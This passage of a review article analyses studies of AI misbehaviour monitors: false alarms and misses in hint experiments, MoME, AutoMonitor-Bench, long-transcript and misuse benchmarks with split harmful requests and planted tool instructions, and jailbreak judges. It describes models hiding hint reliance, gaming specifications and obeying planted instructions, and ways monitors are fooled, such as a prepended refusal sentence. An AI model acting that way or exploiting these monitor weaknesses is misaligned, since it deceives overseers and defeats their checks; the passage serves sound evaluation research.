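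The first column is from the paper. The other columns are reconstructions, which are approximate because the published scores are averages over hints and datasets. The reconstructed share of answers switched to the hint is only a few points below the paper's figure, which is about 27% and falls to 20% in larger models.

The last column does not depend on which cases the monitor flagged. Out of 100 cases from Qwen3-14B, the monitor left about 12 unflagged. Even if all 12 were kept answers, it must have flagged at least about 50 of the 62 kept answers, or 80%. So the main conclusion holds, and the over-sensitivity score understates the problem because it divides by all cases.

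The true minimum could be lower, however. The flag rate covers both a model's reasoning and its final response, and the paper says it combines the two as it does for open reliance on hints, with a formula that assumes independence. If the monitor flagged 65% of the reasoning and 65% of the responses, the formula would give 88%. But if it flagged the same cases both times, only 65% of cases would be flagged, and the minimum for Qwen3-14B would drop to about 44% of kept answers, which is still a very high false alarm rate.

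The reason for these flags is less clear. By the same reconstruction, the separate judge found that the models openly relied on the hint in only about 2% to 12% of cases, so the monitor must usually have flagged something else, or influence that the model had not stated. Some of those flags may have been fair under the monitor's broad prompt. A high flag rate alone cannot show whether the monitor had a low threshold, a wide definition of misbehaviour or poor discrimination.

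The evidence on misses is much weaker. For Qwen3-14B, the 12 unflagged cases could include anywhere from 0 to 12 of the 19 switched answers, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds. The low escape scores therefore do not show that the monitor caught most hint-following.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that when a hint is wrong, anyone who knows the hint can usually tell from the answer alone whether the model followed it. A simple rule that flagged every answer matching the hint would catch all the answers that switched because of it, and would raise false alarms only when a model had made the same mistake without help. The paper therefore uses correct hints in its own experiment.

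Some of the comparisons between monitored models do not hold when flag rates are reconstructed. Yang, Wu and colleagues report that more accurate models had higher over-sensitivity scores, and take this to mean that better models trigger more flags. In the DeepSeek family, however, the reconstructed flag rate fell from 95% to 84% as model size increased. The score rose from 31% to 55% because the larger models kept twice as many of their answers.

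The paper also warns that more capable models are better at evading the monitor, because escape scores rose with model size in the DeepSeek family. That rise, too, could come entirely from the falling flag rate, even if the monitor didn't miss a larger share of the switched answers. In the Qwen family, however, the smallest model had the highest escape score.

When two monitors read the same transcripts, the shares of answers kept and switched are the same for both, so the monitor that flags more cases will always get a higher over-sensitivity score and a lower escape score. The "opposite" results therefore show that GPT-4o-mini flagged many more cases than GPT-5-nano, but not which was better at telling the two kinds of case apart. They are still good evidence that the choice of monitor matters, since anyone who used GPT-4o-mini to measure misbehaviour would have reported far more of it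 than someone who used GPT-5-nano.

### Training a monitor to quote its evidence

Yang, Wu and colleagues tried to build a better monitor with a method called MoME ("Monitor model Misbehavior and give Evidence"). The monitor must return a structured report instead of a verdict with a free-form explanation. It checks for eight kinds of misbehaviour and gives each problem it finds a category, a severity and exact quotations, followed by a short rationale and a confidence score.

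Exact quotations make a report easier to check, and the team used them to discard reports with invented evidence before training. But an accurate quotation can still support a wrong accusation. In the metadata case, for example, the monitor could have quoted the model mentioning the tag. The prompt also contains instructions that can conflict. The monitor must report nothing if the evidence is insufficient, but must also flag any behaviour that could plausibly harm safety in general.

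The team then used disagreements between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano as training data. Between them, the two monitors wrote 22,448 well-formed MoME reports on Qwen3-4B's transcripts. From these the team took 7,352 pairs in which the monitors disagreed about the same transcript and one was right. They trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred report in each pair and less likely to write the other. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate 6,000 good reports.

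This is a sensible way to use two monitors that err in opposite directions, because every pair shows the monitor being trained a case where the two disagree. The labels are less satisfactory because they depend partly on whether the monitored model's answer was correct, and failing to flag an incorrect answer counts as an error. The researchers note that wrong answers were often due to the hint, but some must have been mistakes unrelated to it. A monitor trained on such labels may learn to treat a wrong answer as misbehaviour.

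To compare the monitors, the team combined the two earlier scores into a Monitor Effectiveness Score, the harmonic mean of (1 − escape score) and (1 − over-sensitivity score). The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays low if either part is low. The paper reports a score for each of the eight hints on each of the four datasets, since it counts the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers separately. These are the simple averages of the 32 scores:

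| Monitor, using the MoME prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, no extra training | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained to imitate good reports | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on preference pairs | 83.4 |

The preference-trained monitor was the best on six of the eight hints for the two AIME sets if ties count, but it led on only four for GPQA and two for the moral questions. The paper's description of it as the best on six hints is therefore true only of the AIME sets. Compared with the same model before training, the monitor did better in 16 of the 32 combinations, worse in 14 and the same in two. Many of the gains were small, and its average was slightly lower. Its largest gain was 11 points, for validation functions on AIME 2025, and its largest loss was 29 points, for unauthorised access on GPQA.

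Even these differences are weak evidence of which monitor is better, because the effectiveness score has the same flaw as the scores it combines. Suppose 20 out of 100 models shown a hint switch to the hinted answer and the other 80 keep their own. A perfect monitor flags exactly the 20 that switched. Its 20% flag rate gives it over-sensitivity and escape scores of 16% each and an effectiveness score of 84. A monitor that never flags anything has an over-sensitivity score of zero, an escape score of 20% and an effectiveness score of 89.

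The reconstructed rates suggest this happened in practice. If the transcripts in this test came from Qwen3-4B, as the training transcripts did, a monitor that never flagged anything would have averaged about 84, roughly the same as the two best monitors in the table. One that flagged everything would have averaged about 58, almost exactly GPT-4o-mini's result.

The gains and losses also fit a monitor that simply learned to flag less. The validation-function hint rarely swayed Qwen3-4B, so flagging less improves the effectiveness score, and the average for that hint rose from 91 to 95 after preference training. The unauthorised-access hint swayed the model more than half the time, so a monitor that flags less misses more cases, and the average fell from 83 to 69. The team must have had verdicts and outcomes for individual transcripts to build the training pairs, so they could have counted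 the false alarms and misses directly.

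## Benchmarks with labelled good and bad answers

AutoMonitor-Bench counts a monitor's false alarms and misses on 1,505 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but one is labelled "benign" and the other "misbehaviour". The monitor reads one answer at a time and cannot do well by judging the request alone.

### Where the answers come from

The pairs fall into three categories, and the labels have a different basis in each.

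| Category | Samples | Bad answer | Benign answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations: code | 976 | Code with a security hole | Secure code for the same task |
| Safety and permission violations: questions | 196 | The reply that people found more harmful | The reply they preferred |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | The wrong answer that a hint suggested | The right answer |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Exploits a loophole in the task | Does what the task intended |

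For the sycophancy category, Yang, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 answer questions with and without a misleading hint. They kept a question only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it. This excludes answers that were wrong for unrelated reasons, which weakened the earlier experiment's training labels. It also means that a rule flagging every answer that matches the hint would make no errors in this category.

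For specification gaming, the team added temptations to existing test questions. One is a promised bonus for finishing today, another is a review bot that reads the author's notes, and a third is a system that trusts the model's own report of whether the tests passed. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 wrote the answers, and two doctoral students trained in psychology and data science checked the labels. The paper calls the students domain experts, which seems overstated because the questions include digital forensics and judgement tests for junior doctors.

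### How far the monitors differ

The team tested 22 models as monitors, mostly ones that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the strongest models of the time are largely absent. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false alarm rates varied about as widely. The table shows how ten of the models rank among the 22 on each measure, where 1 means the fewest errors.

| Monitor | Position on misses | Position on false alarms |
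|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 22 |
| GLM-4.7 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 14 | 6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22 | 8 |

Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.54, though with only 22 models this estimate is imprecise (the rough 95% interval is −0.78 to −0.15). If the monitors were equally good at telling good answers from bad and differed only in their thresholds, the correlation would be much closer to −1. It accounts for only about 29% of the variance, so the monitors must also differ in how well they tell good answers from bad or in what they count as misbehaviour.

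No monitor entirely avoids the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but some handle it better than others. Going by the leaderboard's order, 14 of the 22 monitors had both more misses and more false alarms than at least one other monitor. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, did worse than Gemini-2.5-Flash on both measures, so there is no reason to choose it over Gemini on these results. No single monitor beat any of the remaining eight on both measures. Of those eight, Yang, Hu and colleagues pick out GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast as the best balanced. Both raised very few false alarms and had middling miss rates.

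The leaderboard also shows that GPT-4o-mini raises more false alarms and misses less than GPT-5-nano when each error is counted properly, a question the hint experiment left open.

On AutoMonitor-Bench's sycophancy cases, the four monitors with published category figures had false alarm rates of only 14% to 25% when asked for a bare yes or no. In the hint experiment, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite seems to have flagged most of the answers that resisted a hint. The difference is probably due to the benign cases. Judging by the team's filter and printed example, AutoMonitor-Bench's benign answers were written without the hint, so they never discuss it. The hint experiment's benign cases included answers that discussed the hint at length before rejecting it, and its monitor was given a long list of signs to look for.

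The same four monitors raised false alarms much more often on specification gaming, at rates of 47% to 65%. The requests in this category contain a lot of bait, and a monitor may react to the bait even when it has no effect on the answer.

### What the prompt changes

Besides the yes-or-no prompt and the longer one that requires quoted evidence, the team tried a few-shot prompt, which shows some labelled examples and then asks for only a verdict. These are the overall results for the four monitors, with d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from the two error rates.

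| Monitor | Prompt | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no | 36% | 32% | 0.8 |
| | Quoted evidence | 25% | 50% | 0.7 |
| | Few-shot | 18% | 48% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes or no | 17% | 41% | 1.2 |
| | Quoted evidence | 13% | 53% | 1.1 |
| | Few-shot | 22% | 35% | 1.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Yes or no | 15% | 36% | 1.4 |
| | Quoted evidence | 7% | 58% | 1.3 |
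| | Few-shot | 11% | 46% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes or no | 30% | 39% | 0.8 |
| | Quoted evidence | 20% | 36% | 1.2 |
| | Few-shot | 30% | 29% | 1.1 |

Asking for evidence made three of the four monitors less careful. Gemini-2.5-Flash's false alarms rose from 36% to 58%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 32% to 50%. Both monitors also had fewer misses, and d′ barely changed, which is what a lower threshold would produce. GPT-4o-mini changed most on sycophancy, where its misses fell from 29% to 11% and its false alarms rose from 25% to 55%.

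Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that monitors asked for quotations over-interpret whatever text is easy to quote. That may be right, but the evidence prompt also includes an instruction to look for "misbehavior-driven features" that could reduce safety or reliability. This category is broader than misbehaviour and could include merely careless answers. The instruction to report nothing if the evidence is insufficient evidently did not offset this. Testing a prompt that adds only the request for quotations would show which part mattered.

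Few-shot examples made GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash flag more and DeepSeek-V3 flag less. The paper concludes that prompts mainly shift the operating point without making the monitor more reliable, and the results for these three models fit that conclusion quite well.

Qwen3-14B is the exception. Asking it for evidence reduced its misses from 30% to 20% and its false alarms from 39% to 36%. The examples left its misses unchanged and cut its false alarms to 29%. So a better prompt can sometimes improve discrimination. Someone who would recommend the evidence prompt after testing it only on Qwen3-14B might well have dropped it after testing it only on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

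### Training on one kind of misbehaviour

The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to see whether training on misbehaviour that is easy to collect would help it recognise other kinds. The full training set had 153,581 examples of safety violations and sycophancy, and none of specification gaming. Each cell below gives the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Training data | Insecure code | Sycophancy questions | Gaming in code | Gaming in questions |
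|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 29% | 54% / 5% | 49% / 35% | 33% / 11% |
| Insecure code | 0% / 3% | 57% / 2% | 86% / 6% | 47% / 0% |
| Sycophancy questions | 21% / 67% | 5% / 66% | 7% / 89% | 1% / 64% |
| Everything | 0% / 2% | 17% / 16% | 70% / 7% | 35% / 2% |

Training on insecure code made the monitor almost perfect at recognising insecure code. But the training and test examples came from the same kind of synthetic source, so part of the gain may reflect regularities in that source. After this training, the monitor missed 86% of cases of gaming in code, up from 49%. The paper calls this negative transfer, meaning that learning one task damaged performance on another.

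However, false alarms on gaming in code fell at the same time. Before training, the model flagged 51% of the gaming answers and 35% of the benign ones, which is not much better than guessing. After training, it flagged 14% and 6%. Its d′ was about 0.4 before and 0.5 afterwards, so the training seems to have raised the monitor's threshold for flagging code without making it worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

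Training on sycophancy questions had the reverse effect. False alarms rose to between 64% and 93% across the six groups of test cases, and misses nearly vanished because the monitor flagged almost everything. Its overall accuracy fell even on sycophancy questions, from about 70% to 64%. The training examples did not have to come in pairs, so bad examples may have outnumbered good ones and taught the model to flag by default.

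The result did not fully carry over to a larger model. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on the same sycophancy data, false alarms ranged from 18% to 79%. On gaming in questions, which the training had not covered, misses fell from 37% to 12% while false alarms rose only from 13% to 21%. That looks like some real generalisation, though the paper stresses that it was weak overall.

Training on everything gives a similar reason to doubt the paper's gloomier conclusion. The 8B model's misses on gaming in code rose from 43% to 78%, but its false alarms fell from 47% to 0.7%, or about one benign answer in 149. Before training, it could hardly tell gaming from honest code. Afterwards, its discrimination had probably improved a great deal, but its threshold for flagging had become too strict. A user with access to the monitor's probabilities might recover many of the missed cases by lowering that threshold.

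### Benign answers that may be harmful

The labels in AutoMonitor-Bench are least trustworthy in the part that uses HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about chatbot replies. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe how they built it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Paid workers tried to get a chatbot to say harmful things. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, using their own idea of harm. AutoMonitor-Bench labels the reply they picked as misbehaviour and the other as benign.

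But the less harmful of two replies may still be harmful. If someone asks how to steal a car and both replies explain how, the vaguer explanation gets the benign label. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the preferred replies and judged 43.7% of them harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for instance by answering with nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 11.8% were the sort of refusal or explanation one would want.

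The researchers made these judgements, and other readers might judge differently. But the original labels were not very consistent either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

A correct flag on one of these harmful "benign" replies counts as a false alarm. Write h for the share of supposedly benign replies that are harmful, t for the share of those that the monitor flags, and f for its false alarm rate on replies that really are benign. The benchmark then measures:

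measured false alarm rate = h × t + (1 − h) × f

If 44% of the replies labelled benign are actually harmful (h = 44%), a perfect monitor would have a measured false alarm rate of 44%. Untrained Qwen3-4B had a measured rate of 51% on these questions and caught 83% of the replies labelled as misbehaviour. If it caught the harmful replies labelled benign equally often, its real false alarm rate was about 26%. The real rate is probably somewhat higher, because the preferred replies were the milder ones and the monitor would have caught fewer of them.

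Two features of the data could make the problem worse. The team removed replies of fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which took out many short refusals and left a larger share of harmful replies. The workers also continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so the earlier turns of a "benign" conversation can contain harmful text. The opposite error is also possible. Some of the workers' questions were innocuous, such as whether time only flows forward, so even the worse reply may have been harmless. If a monitor correctly passed that reply, the benchmark would count it as a miss.

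Training on such labels can reward the wrong behaviour. After Yang, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on this kind of data, its measured false alarm rate on the same kind of question fell from 51% to 16%. If 44 of every 100 test replies labelled benign were really harmful, the trained monitor, which flagged only 16 of every 100, must have missed at least 28 of the harmful ones. It would have learned to predict which replies the workers preferred and to tolerate moderate harm.

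This cannot explain the benchmark's high overall false alarm rates, because the HH-RLHF part supplies only 98 of the 1,505 benign answers. If 44% of those 98 were harmful and a monitor flagged all the harmful ones, they would add about three percentage points to its overall false alarm rate, whereas Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate was 36% with the plainest prompt.

### What an even split hides

Half of the benchmark's answers are bad. At that base rate, Gemini-2.5-Flash's error rates with the yes-or-no prompt imply a precision of 70%. The same error rates would give a precision of 17% at the 8% base rate that *PreAct-Bench* assumes, and about 2% if one answer in a hundred were bad.

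An even split between good and bad answers can also change which prompt looks better. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the benchmark would be about 66% with the yes-or-no prompt and 67% with the few-shot prompt. But if the monitor read 1,000 answers, ten of them bad, the few-shot prompt would catch about two more of the ten and raise almost 160 more false alarms.

Each benign answer in the benchmark is paired with a bad answer to the same request, so many of the requests are harmful, misleading or full of temptations. Most real requests are not like this, so a monitor that flags 36% of these benign answers might flag far fewer in ordinary traffic, although the benchmark cannot measure how many.

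### Benign transcripts that grow long

Most answers in AutoMonitor-Bench are at most a few thousand tokens long, but an agent's transcript can be many times longer. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors on transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. The study lengthened the transcripts with extra searches of emails and files. Each malicious transcript had a benign version without the violation, and the monitors rated how suspicious each one was on a scale from 1 to 5.

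The researchers report that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Their main measure, the difference between the two groups' average scores, fell to roughly zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. Raising the threshold would not help such a monitor, because doing so would remove true alarms as fast as false ones.

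The paper calls the disappearing difference in scores paranoia. The difference could disappear because benign transcripts came to look more suspicious, but also because the monitor missed the violation and gave both versions a low score. Some violations were very easy to miss, such as one wrong letter in a payee's email address.

The transcripts' content changed along with their length. In the transcripts with the misspelled address, the added searches made up about 15% of the shortest ones and 57% of the longest. A monitor might treat so much aimless searching as odd, although its instructions said that looking at available information is never suspicious. The study gives good reason to test monitors on long benign transcripts, but it is weaker evidence that length alone causes false alarms.

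### Monitors under the same limit on false alarms

Miss rates are easier to compare when every monitor keeps its false alarms below the same limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors this way on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool returns text with a planted instruction, and the agent either obeys or ignores it.

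The monitors gave each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10, usually the average of five readings. The researchers then used the most sensitive threshold at which a monitor flagged no more than 10% of the benign transcripts. They chose the threshold using the same transcripts they used for the results, but choosing it with separate transcripts barely changed the share of attacks caught.

The table shows results for a prompt that gives the monitor the whole conversation so far and asks how malicious the agent's latest action is. "Area" is the area under the ROC curve. The last column covers harmful conversations in which the agent refuses to continue.

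| Monitor | Split requests caught | Area | Planted instructions caught | Area | Refusals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 97% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 0.97 | 97% | 0.98 | 35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95% | 0.95 | 99.7% | 0.99 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 95% | 0.95 | 99.8% | 0.98 | 40% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95% | 0.94 | 74% | 0.92 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.97 | 79% | 0.94 | 58% |
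| Qwen3.5 9B | 93% | 0.95 | 88% | 0.96 | 32% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 90% | 0.94 | 73% | 0.92 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 78% | 0.90 | 46% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 0.95 | 98% | 0.98 | 2% |

When false alarms are limited, most of the differences between monitors on split requests disappear, and eight of the ten monitors caught between 90% and 97%. On planted instructions, the share caught still ranged from 46% to 99.9%, and the area under the curve varied with it. The monitors therefore differ in how well they separate good answers from bad ones on this task, and no choice of threshold would make them equal. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the larger models did better.

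Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly on split requests because the service that ran it returned only one reading per step, so all its scores were whole numbers. A threshold of 9 would have flagged 14.5% of the benign transcripts, which is over the limit, so the researchers had to use 10. At that threshold, it flagged no benign transcripts and only 55% of the harmful ones. Its area under the curve was as good as most of the others', and averaging several readings might well have provided a usable threshold between 9 and 10.

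Technical faults can also look like differences between monitors. When Pramod and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with its default setting, which makes it reason at length before answering, it reached its token limit before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest score each time. With one of the prompts, the area under the curve was 0.50, the same as guessing, and it rose to 0.97 with the reasoning turned off. The researchers suggest reporting how many distinct scores a monitor produces, since the fault reduced that number from 303 to 10.

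In some comparisons, changing the prompt mattered more than changing the model. Another prompt asked how malicious the tasks in the conversation were overall. On planted instructions, six of the nine monitors tested with this prompt could not meet the 10% limit on false alarms at any threshold. The benign transcripts also contained the planted instruction, but the agent ignored it. Gemma 4 gave 63% of these transcripts the maximum score, so any threshold low enough to flag anything would flag at least 63% of them. When the prompt asked about the agent's latest action instead, Gemma 4 caught 99.7% of the attacks within the limit.

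Guard models also had trouble with planted instructions. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the split requests but only 49% of the planted instructions. Replacing its built-in list of harms with the benchmark's list raised these figures to 89% and 52%. Neither list has a category for an agent that obeys someone other than its user.

A 10% limit on the false alarm rate is also generous. If one transcript in a hundred were harmful, and a monitor caught 95% of the harmful ones with a false alarm rate of 10%, about 9% of the transcripts it flagged would be harmful. With a limit of 2%, Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of main prompt and attack type.

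Even among the correct flags, many come before the agent has done anything that the benchmark counts as harmful. Whichever prompt Gemma 4 used, its first flag on split requests fell between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in at most half of the harmful transcripts. Of the 21 early flags that the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, 2 were on steps that were already harmful, and 1 had no good reason. Most of these flags were premature by the benchmark's definition, but a company might still want them.

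The refusals show that a limit on false alarms holds only for the kind of benign transcript used to set it. Pramod and colleagues cut harmful conversations short at the first harmful step and had the agent refuse to take it. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary benign transcripts, nine of the ten monitors flagged between 29% and 58% of these refusal transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged only 2% because its threshold was unusually strict. With the prompt about the whole conversation, the same nine flagged between 82% and 99%, and most gave the refusal message itself a score of 8 or more out of 10.

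Gemma 4 wrote the refusals, the agents' other messages in the split-request transcripts and the simulated tool results, so real conversations might give different rates. Some of these flags are also arguably not mistakes. The transcripts are benign by the benchmark's definition because the agent did nothing harmful, but the user was still trying to misuse it. A company that wants to find such users would count many of these flags as correct.

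## Studies that give the same transcripts to several monitors

Researchers who measure how openly models reason usually use one classifier and publish one figure per model. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much such figures depend on the classifier by running three classifiers on the same 10,276 reasoning traces. The traces came from 12 open models answering multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. In every case the model had switched to the hinted answer, and each classifier judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

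| Classifier | How it decides | Admitted | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Looks for phrases such as "professor said" | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Pipeline | Keywords first, then a majority vote of three language models on traces with no match | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 judges every trace | 69.7% | 30.3% |

A verdict of "not admitted" counts against the model, because it means the model followed the hint without disclosing it. Sonnet was therefore the strictest of the three, and the pipeline was the most lenient. The keyword figure is less certain than the others because it matches Young's breakdown by model, but his breakdown by hint type implies about 82%.

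The choice of classifier also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9% of its cases admitted, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third, while Seed-1.6-Flash came last both times. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but the 95% interval is wide (0.16 to 0.90) because there were only 12 models.

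### Agreement beyond chance

The pipeline and Sonnet differed most on sycophancy hints, which told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer.

| | Sonnet: admitted | Sonnet: not admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: admitted | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: not admitted | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

They agreed on 1,149 of the 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, since a classifier that nearly always answers "admitted" will often match another one's "admitted". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

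kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The pipeline gave "admitted" verdicts in 97.2% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. If each assigned its verdicts at random at those rates, both would give "admitted" in 52.4% of cases (0.972 × 0.539) and "not admitted" in 1.3% (0.028 × 0.461), so they would agree by chance in 53.7%. They actually agreed in 56.5%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

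Sonnet agreed with 54 of the pipeline's 56 adverse verdicts, but kappa was only 0.06 because the two classifiers gave adverse verdicts at different rates. Even if Sonnet had agreed with all 56, kappa would have been only 0.064. A difference in threshold could produce this pattern, although here the cause seems to be a difference in definition.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a test of methods for provoking failures in language models, two judges agreed on 87% of cases but had a kappa of −0.05, because both counted at least 90% of the cases as failures. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 also agreed with human annotators 87% of the time, but the kappa was 0.71. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.76.

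McNemar's test checks only whether two classifiers have different overall rates, using the cases on which they disagree. The statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), where b is the number of cases that only the pipeline labeled "admitted" and c is the number that only Sonnet did. When the underlying rates are equal, b and c should be similar, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For sycophancy it is (883 − 2)² ÷ 885, or 877. A low value would not show that the classifiers agree, because 300 disagreements in each direction would give zero.

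| Hint | Pipeline: admitted | Sonnet: admitted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency: the model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata: a tag containing an answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Unethical: a stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Grader: the answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

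The two classifiers' rates differed significantly for every hint (McNemar's test). On grader hints, the rates were only three points apart, but the classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases, 313 in one direction and 230 in the other.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young traces most of the disagreement to two definitions of an admission. The keyword list counts any mention of the hint as an admission, while Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword list records an admission, but Sonnet does not, because it treats the mention as incidental.

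Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. Every model in these cases had changed its answer to match the hint, so a claim to have reached that answer independently is probably untrue. Sonnet's verdict therefore makes sense if the question is whether the model was candid. A mention of the hint may be enough for a reviewer who only wants a warning that one was present. Young had no human labels, so his data cannot show which classifier made more mistakes under either definition.

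It is harder to tell how much the choice of language model contributed. The prompts printed in Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), show that the pipeline's three language models received the same question as Sonnet, which was whether the hint was "load-bearing". They had to answer no if the reasoning mentioned the hint only to dismiss, question or independently verify it. Only the keyword stage therefore used the looser definition. On sycophancy hints, keywords alone found admissions in 96.8% of cases and the full pipeline in 97.3%. If those figures are right, the three models added only about ten admissions, and nearly all of the 883 disputed cases were disagreements between a word list and a language model.

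The traces that the pipeline rejected allow a partial comparison between language models. The pipeline rejected a trace only if no keyword matched and a majority of the three models answered no. It rejected 1,791 traces, and Sonnet answered yes to the same question for 722 of them (40%). But the three models saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, while Sonnet saw up to 8,000, including the beginning and the end. Many traces were longer than 4,000 characters, so Sonnet may have read admissions that the other models never saw. Isolating the effect of the model would require giving every monitor the same text and the same question, without a keyword stage.

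### Four judges of the same jailbreaks

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 responses to harmful requests. Each label was the majority vote of three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, a guard model trained to recognise successful jailbreaks. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short written rubric.

| Judge | Precision | Harmful responses caught | False alarm rate | All responses flagged |
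|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The paper gives precision and the share of harmful responses caught, and the other two columns can be calculated from them. Qwen2.5-7B correctly flagged 47 responses, which was 17.4% of the harmful ones, so about 270 responses were harmful and 326 harmless. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the 270, or 263. Its precision was 83.5%, so it must have flagged 315 responses in all. The other 52 flags were false alarms, about 16% of the harmless responses.

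People judged 45% of the responses harmful. A researcher measuring how often the jailbreaks worked would have reported a figure from 3% to 53%, depending on which automated judge they used.

Gao concludes that the trained classifier flags too much and that prompted models flag too little. That fits the two Qwen models, but Phi raised almost as many false alarms as the classifier and missed 35% of the harmful responses, compared with the classifier's 3%. Phi and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally good at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 1.5 and 1.4 by the standard formula, so they seem to differ mainly in their threshold for flagging. The classifier had the highest false alarm rate of the four monitors, but it was also much better than the others at telling the two kinds of response apart, with a d′ of about 2.9.

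However, the test conditions favored the classifier. It ran with its official prompts on data that its developers had collected to validate it. Gao did not tune the rubric for the general models and accepts that its wording may explain some of their misses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same classifier was one of the judges that did little better than chance on responses another judge had already flagged.

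Surface wording also strongly affected the general models' verdicts. When Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses that these models had correctly flagged, the models stopped flagging between 39% and 88% of them, compared with 0.4% for the classifier.

Specialised filters can also rely on superficial features. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by the AI safety organisation CeSIA, tested filters on the market and general models from early 2025 on users' requests instead of models' responses. Some filters flagged every request written in a known jailbreak format, even one for a hot chocolate recipe, but missed dangerous questions that users asked directly. General models with a one-line prompt did better overall. The advantage of specialised training in Gao's results may therefore not extend to other tasks or to stronger general models.

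### Current models and clearer definitions

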